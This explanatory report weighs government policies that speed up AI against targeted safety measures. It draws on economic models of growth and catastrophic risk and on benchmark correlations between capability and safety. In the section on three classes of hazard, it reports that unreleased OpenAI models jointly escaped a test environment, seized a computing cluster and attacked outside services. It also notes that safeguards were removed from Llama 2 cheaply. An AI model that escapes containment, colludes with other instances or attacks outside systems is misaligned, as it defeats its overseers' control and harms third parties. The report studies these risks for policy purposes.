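# Promoting AI while limiting its hazards: how governments combine growth policy with targeted safety measures

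## What the two kinds of policy are and why governments want both

Governments have two kinds of policy on artificial intelligence (AI). They promote the technology by funding chips and research, speeding up permits for data centres, admitting skilled workers and buying AI systems for their own use. They also guard against particular dangers, such as a model that helps somebody build a virus or break into a power grid. Each kind of policy can support or undermine the other, and the central question is when a country can have more and better AI without a matching rise in danger.

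An *acceleration policy* is a government action that aims to increase the general ability, supply or use of AI. For example, the American CHIPS Act of 2022 put federal money into domestic chip factories. A *targeted safety measure* is a rule, programme or payment that deals with one specific hazard rather than with AI in general. One such measure would require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their orders and customers, which would make engineered viruses harder to obtain without placing any requirements on AI developers.

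A *policy portfolio* is the whole set of a government's AI policies, which should be judged by their joint effect. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan contains both growth policies and safety measures. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, sums up its direction as "speed first, safeguards later", but the plan also calls for DNA companies to screen sequences and verify customers, as the Institute for Progress points out in *Preparing for launch*. In *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, an essay from just before President Trump's second term, Brundage warns that policies that make sense individually can fail in combination. For example, the CHIPS Act's federal funding brought chip factories under federal environmental review, which might delay construction by at least two years, according to a 2024 estimate in the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*.

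*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. It is the most physical ingredient of AI, so it is the easiest for a government to influence. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues that policy can durably shape access to compute, but not to algorithms or training data. Demand for compute has grown steeply. The Manhattan Institute estimated that training a single leading model took about 10 megawatts of constant power in 2022 and 100 in 2024, and extrapolated to 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of one nuclear plant, for 2026.

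A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In 2024 the term covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now far behind. Because the models covered keep changing, lawmakers want a proxy they can write into law, usually the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act puts models above 10²⁵ operations in a "systemic risk" class, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a narrower test proposed by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It requires more than 10²⁵ operations, plus either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Anthropic proposes switching later to tests of what a model can do, because it expects the compute needed for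 a dangerous model to fall.

A model has *open weights* if anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its maker can then no longer control how it is used. Openness helps researchers and small firms, but it also makes safeguards easier to remove. The Manhattan Institute cites an experiment in which researchers removed them from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Fist and colleagues estimate that open-weight and Chinese models are about eight months behind the frontier. If that is right, a safeguard that exists only in closed American models delays misuse by roughly eight months.

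### Two market failures

A firm that pays for research seldom collects all of the benefit. Competitors copy the results, customers gain more than they pay, and some results have no buyer. Suppose a project costs *C* and is worth *B* to society, and the firm can collect a share *a* of *B*. The firm goes ahead only if *aB* > *C*, although society gains whenever *B* > *C*. For example, if a project would cost $40 million and produce $100 million of benefits, a firm that could collect 30 percent would receive only $30 million, so it would not start the project.

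The Institute for Progress gives examples of work in this gap: AI that repeats published experiments to check them, treatments that nobody can patent, and basic neuroscience with no foreseeable commercial use. It also cites Jacob Trefethen, a grantmaker in global health, who lists achievable medical technologies that would together save around 3.6 million lives a year. These technologies, which include a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, will probably not exist within five years.

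Firms also bear only part of the harm they cause, through lawsuits and lost customers. If a safeguard costs *K* and lowers total expected harm by *H*, a firm that would bear a share *b* of that harm installs the safeguard only if *bH* > *K*. For example, a $5 million safeguard that prevents $50 million of expected harm is worthwhile for society, but a firm that would bear 5 percent of the harm doesn't install it because it would save only $2.5 million.

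Liability law is the usual way to raise *b*, and Brundage thinks the market might deal with the problem if companies had to pay for the harm they cause. But liability for AI is unclear, and an accident or attack could do billions of dollars of damage, more than a firm may be able to pay. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Brundage adds that competition already leads companies to release models with faults that they know about and disclose. The Institute for Progress gives a rough sign of underinvestment: research on misuse and misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) made up about 2 percent of AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year in funding. A small share does not prove underinvestment, however, and both *a* and *b* are hard to measure.

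The two failures call for two policy instruments. A general subsidy corrects the first failure but worsens the second if harm grows with activity. A general restriction does the reverse. Supporting research and separately regulating the harm could in principle correct both, provided the regulation can limit the harm without also restricting the research.

This reasoning accounts for only some of the acceleration policy that governments pursue. Frontier developers are not short of money, and the Manhattan Institute, which is keen on American leadership, says most basic AI research needs no government support. It would spend public research money on neglected fields such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It argues for more power plants, chip factories and visas in order to compete with China and to remove obstacles that government created. The playbook describes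 the two aims, keeping the American lead and protecting public safety, as "in tension with each other".

Politicians see reasons for both kinds of policy. Trump has made American leadership in AI a principle and has also called the technology "the most dangerous thing out there". In August 2026 the Institute for Progress warned that a visible disaster or disruption could lead to crude measures such as a broad ban on new data centres. People who mainly want growth therefore have a reason to deal with the worst risks early.

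### The levers of acceleration

Accelerating AI can mean improving the best models or getting existing models into wider use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, separate AI methods, applications and adoption, and argue that the three progress on different timescales. A government can promote one without promoting the others. The sorting below is approximate, since the same data centre can train new models and run existing ones.

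| Lever | What a government does | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Subsidises chip factories; gives researchers time on public clusters | Factories push the frontier; small public clusters spread existing methods |
| Energy and permits | Shortens reviews for power plants and data centres | Pushes the frontier, and adds room to run existing models |
| Data | Opens scientific and government datasets for training | Pushes the frontier in the fields that the data cover |
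| Talent | Gives AI researchers visas and residence | Pushes the frontier |
| Procurement | Buys AI for public offices and the armed forces | Spreads existing models |
| Adoption | Helps schools, hospitals and firms to use AI | Spreads existing models |
| Deregulation | Repeals rules or makes exemptions | Depends on the rule: limits on training hold back the frontier, limits on medical or legal use hold back adoption |

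The effect of public spending on computing power depends on its scale. Biden's budget proposed $30 million for the pilot of a national research cluster, when training GPT-4 alone had cost over $100 million. A cluster of that size lets university scientists work with AI, but it cannot produce a rival to the leading models. With talent, even a few people can matter a great deal. By the Manhattan Institute's figures, about two-thirds of American doctoral students in AI and machine learning come from abroad, and 90 percent of those take a job in the country afterwards. Yet in 2023 an Indian applicant with an advanced degree faced a projected wait of 150 years for permanent residence.

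Data is perhaps the least obvious policy tool. The Institute for Progress notes that AI improves fastest where training data is plentiful and answers are easy to check, so a government can partly choose which abilities AI develops first by opening up neglected datasets.

Accelerating AI by spreading existing models, rather than developing new ones, can still increase risk. If a model has open weights and can already help an attacker, wider access makes that help available to more people.

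### Three classes of hazard

The first class is misuse in biology, where somebody uses AI to design, make or release a dangerous pathogen. According to the Institute for Progress, current models can design working viral genomes and do much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting lab protocols. It is less clear whether this helps novices. Fist and colleagues report that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, though models have improved on every biology benchmark since. They consider biology unusually bad for defenders because AI supplies the knowledge that attackers mostly lack, but not the factories and equipment that defenders mostly lack.

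Cyber misuse of AI means using it to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's cyber abilities double about every five months. The same abilities can help to patch the weaknesses they find, and a patch can go out much faster than a vaccine. The Institute for Progress therefore thinks that speeding up defence may be enough in cybersecurity, whereas parts of biology also need limits on access.

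Loss of control means that a capable system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it in time. This became less hypothetical in July 2026, when several instances of unreleased models at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress adds that Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

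Automated AI research, in which models do the work of building their successors, can speed up the other three hazards and leave less time to prepare for them, so it is better not to count it as a fourth, although such lists often do. People also worry about job losses, faked images and the concentration of power in a few companies, and governments have policies for some of these. But the dispute over slowing AI down is mostly about biology, cyberattacks and control.

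### Who favours what

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, is the best-known case for accelerating AI with few rules. Tran describes it as treating AI development as a moral imperative and a competitive necessity. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, makes a more practical argument against the rules that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report his objection that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which giant laboratories can absorb but the makers of small custom models cannot. Sacks calls this "regulatory capture". In September, he had already challenged the laboratories over why they needed Washington's permission to slow down, which Bolt (2026) covers approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*.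 Amodei answers that only law can bind every company. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump responded to the idea of a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The Manhattan Institute and the Institute for Progress want acceleration with targeted measures. The Manhattan Institute would test only the largest models, raise the threshold if a whole generation of them proved harmless, and leave most narrow systems, such as translation software, alone. Staff of the Institute for Progress start from the cost of stalled progress and want public money to speed up defences in particular, an idea close to differential technology development. For near-term policy on automated research, Fist and colleagues set five conditions. A measure should

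- target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, or speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risk never appears;
- avoid putting more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, emphasise resilience and institutional reform. They sort opinions by whether people take two things seriously: AI's transformative potential, and the human and organisational obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the first seriously, while defenders of existing professions and procedures take only the second. Kapoor and colleagues argue for taking both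 seriously. In medicine, for example, if clinical trials are holding up new drugs, they would look for ways to make trials faster. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they give less weight to keeping them from people who would misuse them and more to society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In Britain, IPPR argues in *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026) that governments should protect people from AI's risks and also deliberately steer the technology towards public value.

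Supporters of a general slowdown differ widely on how much to slow down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. *Future Shock* recounts that Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from present harms such as worker exploitation, and asked for transparency rules instead. Most of the laboratories' leaders now favour *pacing*, deliberately limiting how fast frontier models improve without a general ban. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's argument that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would let safety research catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have backed the general direction.

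The Institute for Progress is also open to pacing, but in a narrower form. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and compute into safety work, defences and wider use of existing models. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think pacing does not go nearly far enough. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI.

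## When faster technological growth raises or lowers the total risk of catastrophe

Amodei's case for pacing is that extra time would make frontier AI safer. Economists have studied the broader question of whether slowing all technological progress makes a catastrophe less likely. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor, think it usually doesn't, because a world with dangerous technology runs some risk in every year that it waits. They study *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, and AI is only one of its possible causes.

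The effect of faster technological growth on total risk depends largely on where the danger comes from. *State risk* accumulates with the time spent at a given level of technology. For example, each year with nuclear arsenals brings another chance of war. *Transition risk*, which some papers call step hazard, comes from each advance to a new level, as when a laboratory first runs a new kind of AI system. Faster growth shortens exposure to state risk, but society must still go through each dangerous transition.

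### Why speed can reduce risk

The *hazard rate*, written δ, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. To find the probability of surviving until year *t*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard over all the years until then and take the exponential of minus the total:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

With a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, civilisation has a 90 percent chance of surviving for a century, 37 percent for a thousand years and almost none for ten thousand. Any constant hazard, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe. Permanent survival is possible only if the *cumulative risk*, X, the total hazard over all future time, is finite. The hazard must therefore fall towards zero quickly enough. If it falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, the total still grows without limit.

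Now suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, and that A keeps rising. Civilisation then passes through each level once, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner can add up the same total level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress at each level, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent there. Doubling the speed halves the time civilisation spends at each level but doesn't change the annual hazard there. A stage of technology that lasts 50 years and has a hazard of 0.2 percent a year adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, and civilisation has about a 90 percent chance of surviving it. If civilisation crosses that stage in 25 years, it adds only 0.05, and the chance of survival rises to about 95 percent.

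Even in this model, faster progress can make the near future more dangerous, because the most dangerous levels of technology arrive sooner. Somebody who cares mostly about the next twenty years might therefore want to slow down, even if somebody who cares about all future time would not. A boom and bust is also bad if the boom takes technology to a more dangerous level, because the bust returns technology to its old path and civilisation has to cross that level again later.

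Stagnation is worse still, because it fixes the hazard rate forever and so makes eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The annual risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

None of this shows that later technology will be safer. If the hazard never falls fast enough, cumulative risk is infinite and a temporary acceleration does not change it. The derivation also requires everything that affects safety to speed up together, which would be hard for a government to achieve.

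### When safety keeps to its own timetable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. They let the hazard rate equal the level of technology times a safety factor:

δ = A × (1 + t)⁻²

The safety factor represents tools and policies that improve over time, regardless of what happens to technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ, the hazard is (1 + t)ᵏ⁻². Cumulative risk is then 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1, and infinite when k is 1 or more. The table applies the formula to several cases.

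| What speeds up | Cumulative risk | Chance of permanent survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| Technology alone, to (1 + t)^0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Technology alone, to (1 + t)^1.5 | Infinite | 0% |
| Technology and safety, both twice as fast | 1 | 37% |
| Safety alone, twice as fast | 0.8 | 44% |

The survival chances are low because the formula starts from a very high hazard. A lower starting hazard would raise all of them except the one that is zero.

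When technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year. After 99 years it is a tenth of its initial level, compared with a thousandth if technology had not sped up. This decline is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe, although an official who looked only at the annual risk would see steady improvement.

A government speeds up AI without speeding up safety work if it funds chips and data centres but leaves model testing, DNA-screening rules and its vaccine programme on their old schedules. Some safety work is hard to speed up because legislatures meet in sessions, clinical trials need time to see whether patients fall ill, and inspectors need training. Other safety work, such as patching software, gets faster as AI improves, so the counterexample describes biology better than cybersecurity. Governments could check a policy portfolio by asking whether each safety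 measure would arrive sooner if advances in AI did.

### Societies that can afford safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let policy respond to technology. A society could consume everything that its technology allows. Or it could keep only a share, *x*, and give up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous processes or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ Aᵅ xᵝ

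where δ̄ sets the overall scale, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep their consumption at its old level, *x* halves and the hazard falls by half. Safety can outrun technology in this way only if β is greater than α, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume.

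A planner chooses *x* at each date to maximise welfare over time, discounting the future. In a poor society extra consumption is very valuable, so the planner gives up none and the hazard rises with technology. Later, people have more to lose and need extra consumption less, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard peaks and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path the *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after the idea that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once the country can afford to clean up.

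Permanent survival is possible only if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly it does so with a risk-aversion number, γ. At γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare has a ceiling. The planner cuts the hazard fast enough only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

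Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, with technology growing by 2 percent a year and a hazard rate that reaches 0.1 percent a year by 2024. The hazard rate peaks around 2049, and the chance of permanent survival from 2024 onwards is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. A safety measure that cut the hazard rate by 3 percent at every date would raise it slightly more. The comparison is rough because they picked some of their numbers to make a clear illustration, but general acceleration does not look like a powerful safety policy in this simulation.

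Faster growth lowers risk in two ways in this model. It shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and the prospect of a richer future gives the planner a reason to protect that future now. Growth lowers risk largely because it leads society to regulate severely sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their paper does not support Andreessen's manifesto if the manifesto means that society should never give up much consumption for safety. They recommend well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general technological progress.

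### When each advance brings its own danger

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Leaving policy aside, cumulative risk becomes

X = ∫ δ̄ Aᵅ Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

Doubling the speed multiplies this total by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 0 (pure state risk), the total halves. If ζ is 1, the total doesn't change. For example, ten experiments that each have a 1 percent chance of ending the world leave about a 90 percent chance of survival, whether they take five years or ten. If ζ is 2, the total doubles.

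If ζ is above 1, the hazard is *convex* in speed, meaning that the hazard rises more than proportionally as speed increases. This could happen if laboratories trained new models faster than testers could examine them, or started on the next generation before they understood the faults of the last.

AI carries both state risk and transition risk. Once a model that could help a bioterrorist has open weights, the danger lasts for as long as defences are weak, so it is like a state risk. Loss of control is more like a transition risk. In the OpenAI breakout, for example, the danger came from building and testing the models.

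A permanent stop, such as the ban on superintelligent AI that Casar and Sanders propose, lowers pure transition risk because civilisation never takes the most dangerous steps. A slowdown delays those steps, and with ζ at 1 it lowers the risk only if somebody uses the extra time to make each step safer. Amodei's argument for pacing depends on safety researchers doing so.

Faster growth is harmless in more cases when policy responds to risk. Once the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which equals 3 if β and γ are both 2. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner gives up more consumption that year, and the same sacrifice protects against more technological steps at once.

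This works only for safety measures that cover many dangers at no extra cost, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that in other plausible models policy would not have this effect. Their example is monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every risky biology experiment at once, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. In AI, better defences against pandemics resemble wastewater monitoring because they help no matter which model an attacker used, while testing frontier models resembles protective equipment because every new model needs its own tests. A country that relies mainly on testing therefore has more reason to worry about rapid AI development than one with strong general defences.

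The 2024 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* mainly concluded that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or speed itself is dangerous. The December 2025 revision (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) focuses instead on the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk, which it finds is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth up to that rate can bring both more consumption and less risk, but beyond it, more consumption means more risk. The safest rate can be finite if transition risk, which comes from developing new technology, is convex in the speed of development. It stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, which comes from remaining at a given level of technology.

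A simple example shows how an intermediate speed can be safest. Suppose that crossing a stage of technology in T years adds 0.001 × T of state risk and 0.4/T of transition risk. The total risk is lowest, at about 4 percent, when the crossing takes 20 years. It rises to about 5 percent if the crossing takes 10 or 40 years, and to about 8.5 percent if it takes 5 or 80. To know whether to speed up or slow down, a government would need to know whether its current pace would take more or less than 20 years.

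If the safest growth rate is positive, zero growth is not the safest option. But the world could already be moving faster than the safest rate, and nobody has measured that rate for AI in particular. Some readers therefore go too far by taking the revision as a general case for speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, concludes from it that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure" and that slowing down is safer only under very narrow conditions.

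### How much risk growth is worth

A government may also care about living standards, and accept some danger to raise them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger is worth accepting. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has the same chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. Society decides how many years to use it, and if people survive, they keep the higher consumption.

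Whether AI's growth justifies its risk of catastrophe depends on the value of a year of life. Common estimates put that value at about $250,000 for an American, or roughly six times annual consumption per person, which is about $40,000. If the annual risk is 1 percent, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of a year's consumption. The year also brings 10 percent more growth, so it is worth having. At a 2 percent risk, the loss rises to 12 percent and exceeds the gain, so society should never start. The break-even risk is about 1.7 percent a year.

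At 1 percent, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ. With log utility, the value of life rises slowly, so consumption must first increase 55-fold. When γ is 2, a 57 percent increase is enough.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Best length of AI use at 1% annual risk | Resulting consumption | Total extinction risk | Best length at 2% annual risk |
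|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 times the start | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times the start | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times the start | 2% | 0 |

Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", but the exercise shows how sensitive the best policy is to them. Nobody can measure the risk, yet under log utility, raising it from 1 to 2 percent changes the best policy from forty years of rapid AI growth to none.

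When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth does little to raise the risk people should accept. In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble, taken when society adopts the AI. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth, and only 7.1 percent for immediate infinite consumption. The two limits are close because either outcome would bring people near the maximum possible welfare.

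Longer lives are an exception because extra years of life offset the risk of death directly, while extra consumption matters less and less to people who already have plenty. If the AI also cuts the ordinary death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk at 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. With γ at 3, the rise is from 1.9 percent to 26.5 percent.

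Surprisingly, giving more weight to future generations strengthens this exception. Without the medical gains, a lower discount rate makes society more cautious, and the risk it would accept in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. When the medical gains are included, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because Jones adds up welfare across everyone alive, so fewer deaths mean a larger population and a larger total. People who don't think a bigger population makes the world better can give the 90 percent figure much less weight.

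The exception supports policies that promote AI that lowers mortality, but gives little support to promoting AI that mostly raises consumption. It also depends on the medical gains and the extinction risk coming from the same system. If narrower, safer models could deliver the treatments, there would be no reason to accept the larger risk.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. He also leaves out safety spending, which *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* addresses. He treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider it worse, and they should accept less risk than he calculates. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare scenarios in which AI takes over key decisions from humans. They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion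 would pay heavily to reduce extinction risk, and might prefer not to build such an AI at all if the risk couldn't be eliminated. This preference reverses only if utility is unbounded, as in the log case, and even then the planner would spend a great deal on safety.

Jones makes similar assumptions about wealth to Trammell and Aschenbrenner but seems to give opposite advice, mainly because the two models differ on the risk society faces if it stops developing technology. In Jones's model, stopping is safe because a world without AI faces no extinction risk, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that dangerous technology already exists and would remain a threat. For AI policy, the danger of stopping therefore depends on how much of the existing risk, for example from nuclear weapons or pandemics, more capable AI would remove.

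### A test case in biology

Biology is one of the few fields where somebody has estimated both the benefits and the dangers of faster progress. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares the benefits of faster science with the chance that it helps people to engineer deadly viruses. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year, through higher incomes and better health over the long run.

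Clancy then supposes that advances in biology soon cause the annual risk of a man-made pandemic to jump. If extinction is ruled out, faster science remains worthwhile as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to annual mortality. That is roughly 12 million deaths a year at the present world population, and the forecasts he uses are substantially lower.

The forecasts come from a tournament with 170 participants, half of them specialists in the risks and half "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term predictions. After long debate, the median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median specialist gave about 10 percent. Clancy calculates that annual mortality from the new dangers is 20 times as high under the specialists' forecasts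 as under the superforecasters', and annual extinction risk is 140 times as high.

The case for faster science depends on which group is right about extinction. If the specialists are right, and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, nobody should want to accelerate science in one version of the model. If the superforecasters are right, holding back would be justified only if the future had enormous value. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But the forecasts are from before May 2024, and AI models have become better at biology since then, so the tournament can't settle which group is right about today's models.

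Clancy also describes how speeding up one field could backfire. Suppose AI, developed mostly in company laboratories, would eventually supply strong defences against engineered viruses. Faster academic biology would then bring these weapons sooner without speeding up the defences. The same danger arises when technology accelerates while safety keeps to a fixed timetable. A government would therefore have a reason to promote the defences first, if it could tell them apart from the weapons.

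### The time of perils and the competent planner

The argument for faster growth depends on the danger being temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea that humanity is in a *time of perils*, an unusually dangerous period after which it will be much safer if it survives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if the hazard rate is high now, humanity can hope for a long future only if this idea is true. That gives us a reason to hope the idea is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

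*Summary*, an account of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, reports that he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but not a sufficient one. The first version of Aschenbrenner's model tied the hazard to how much people consume. Thorstad replies that the most worrying risks come from technology. A rich society that consumes less can still know how to make a virus, so the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

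Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model so that the hazard rises with technology itself and falls only when people sacrifice consumption to control it. They believe the new version survives this criticism, and it does answer the objection to the old formula. But Thorstad's doubt now applies to α and β, which determine whether safety spending can reduce these dangers faster than new technology increases them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it can. If it can't, catastrophe is unavoidable in their model unless consumption falls to zero. Aschenbrenner's original draft similarly allowed that averting catastrophe may be impossible if the danger grows quickly with the economy and safety research yields less and less.

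There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy notes that health has taken a rising share of research and of total spending, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But these measures mostly address familiar dangers, and voters can see the results. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that spending aimed specifically at existential risk was only about $100 million in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out most of the relevant effort, including the consumption that people already forgo because of regulation.

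The assumption of a competent planner is harder to defend. A single planner in charge of the whole world would have no use for nuclear weapons, yet nine states have them. Companies also compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that in a large enough market, firms race to build human-level AI even when the expected value of succeeding is negative. Greater wealth would not solve either problem, because a richer state can spend more on staying ahead of its rivals as well as on safety.

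Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the curve still appears even if their planner discounts the future at an ordinary rate and gives little weight to distant generations. They argue that a slowdown would lower cumulative risk only if policy failed severely and for a long time. They also acknowledge Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal even at a conventional discount rate. Their reply is persuasive about impatience but less so about rivalry, which can last for generations and which their model leaves out.

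Timing creates a further difficulty for AI. In the simulation, technology and potential income grow together at 2 percent a year, and the planner does not start sacrificing consumption for safety until about 2049. If dangerous abilities grow as fast as AI's cyber skills have, while incomes grow at close to their usual rate, governments could not rely on people becoming rich enough to want safety in time and would have to introduce safety measures earlier.

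### Conditions under which growth and risk conflict

Faster growth can raise the danger of catastrophe under any of these conditions:

- New technology arrives sooner, but the protective work follows a schedule that the extra growth doesn't shorten.
- Danger comes from the advances themselves and rises more than in proportion to their speed. If policy already responds well, it must rise more steeply still before speed does harm.
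- A society could permanently decline to take a dangerous step, and growth policy leads it to take that step.
- A boom lifts technology to a more dangerous level for a while, and a bust then returns it to its old path.
- Rivalry, or harm that falls on outsiders, prevents governments and companies from turning extra wealth into safety.
- Catastrophe would come eventually at any speed, so that faster growth can bring it sooner and cost many generations their lives.
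- People care mainly about the next few decades, and those decades contain the most dangerous levels of technology.

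## Whether dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe technology with a single number, so in their model useful and dangerous abilities always advance together. Targeted safety policy assumes that they can be separated. A government that funds AI for medicine and programming hopes that models will improve at both without improving as much at helping somebody make a virus or break into a hospital's computers.

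*Separability* is the degree to which developers or governments can reduce a hazard without reducing general AI capability or its economic use. *Hazard elasticity* is the percentage by which a hazard rises when general AI capability rises by one percent and nobody intervenes. If the elasticity is 2, a model that is 10 percent more capable is roughly 20 percent more hazardous. A hazard that rises steeply with capability can still be highly separable, because an intervention may be able to reduce it while leaving capability and economic use intact.

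### How researchers measure the link

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argued that anyone who reports a better safety score for a method should also report its effect on general capability. A method that raises both may only have made the model more capable, which can help or harm safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, turned this advice into a test and applied it to many models.

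Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are now far behind the frontier. They collected each model's scores on 12 ordinary tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, and put the tests on a common scale. A statistical method called principal component analysis then gave each test a weight, chosen so that the weighted total captured as much of the difference between models as possible:

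capability score = sum of (weight of each test × the model's score on it)

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared each safety ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and −100 percent means it is reversed. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model.

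| What the test measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge related to chemical weapons | −81.1% |
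| Lacking knowledge related to cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% |

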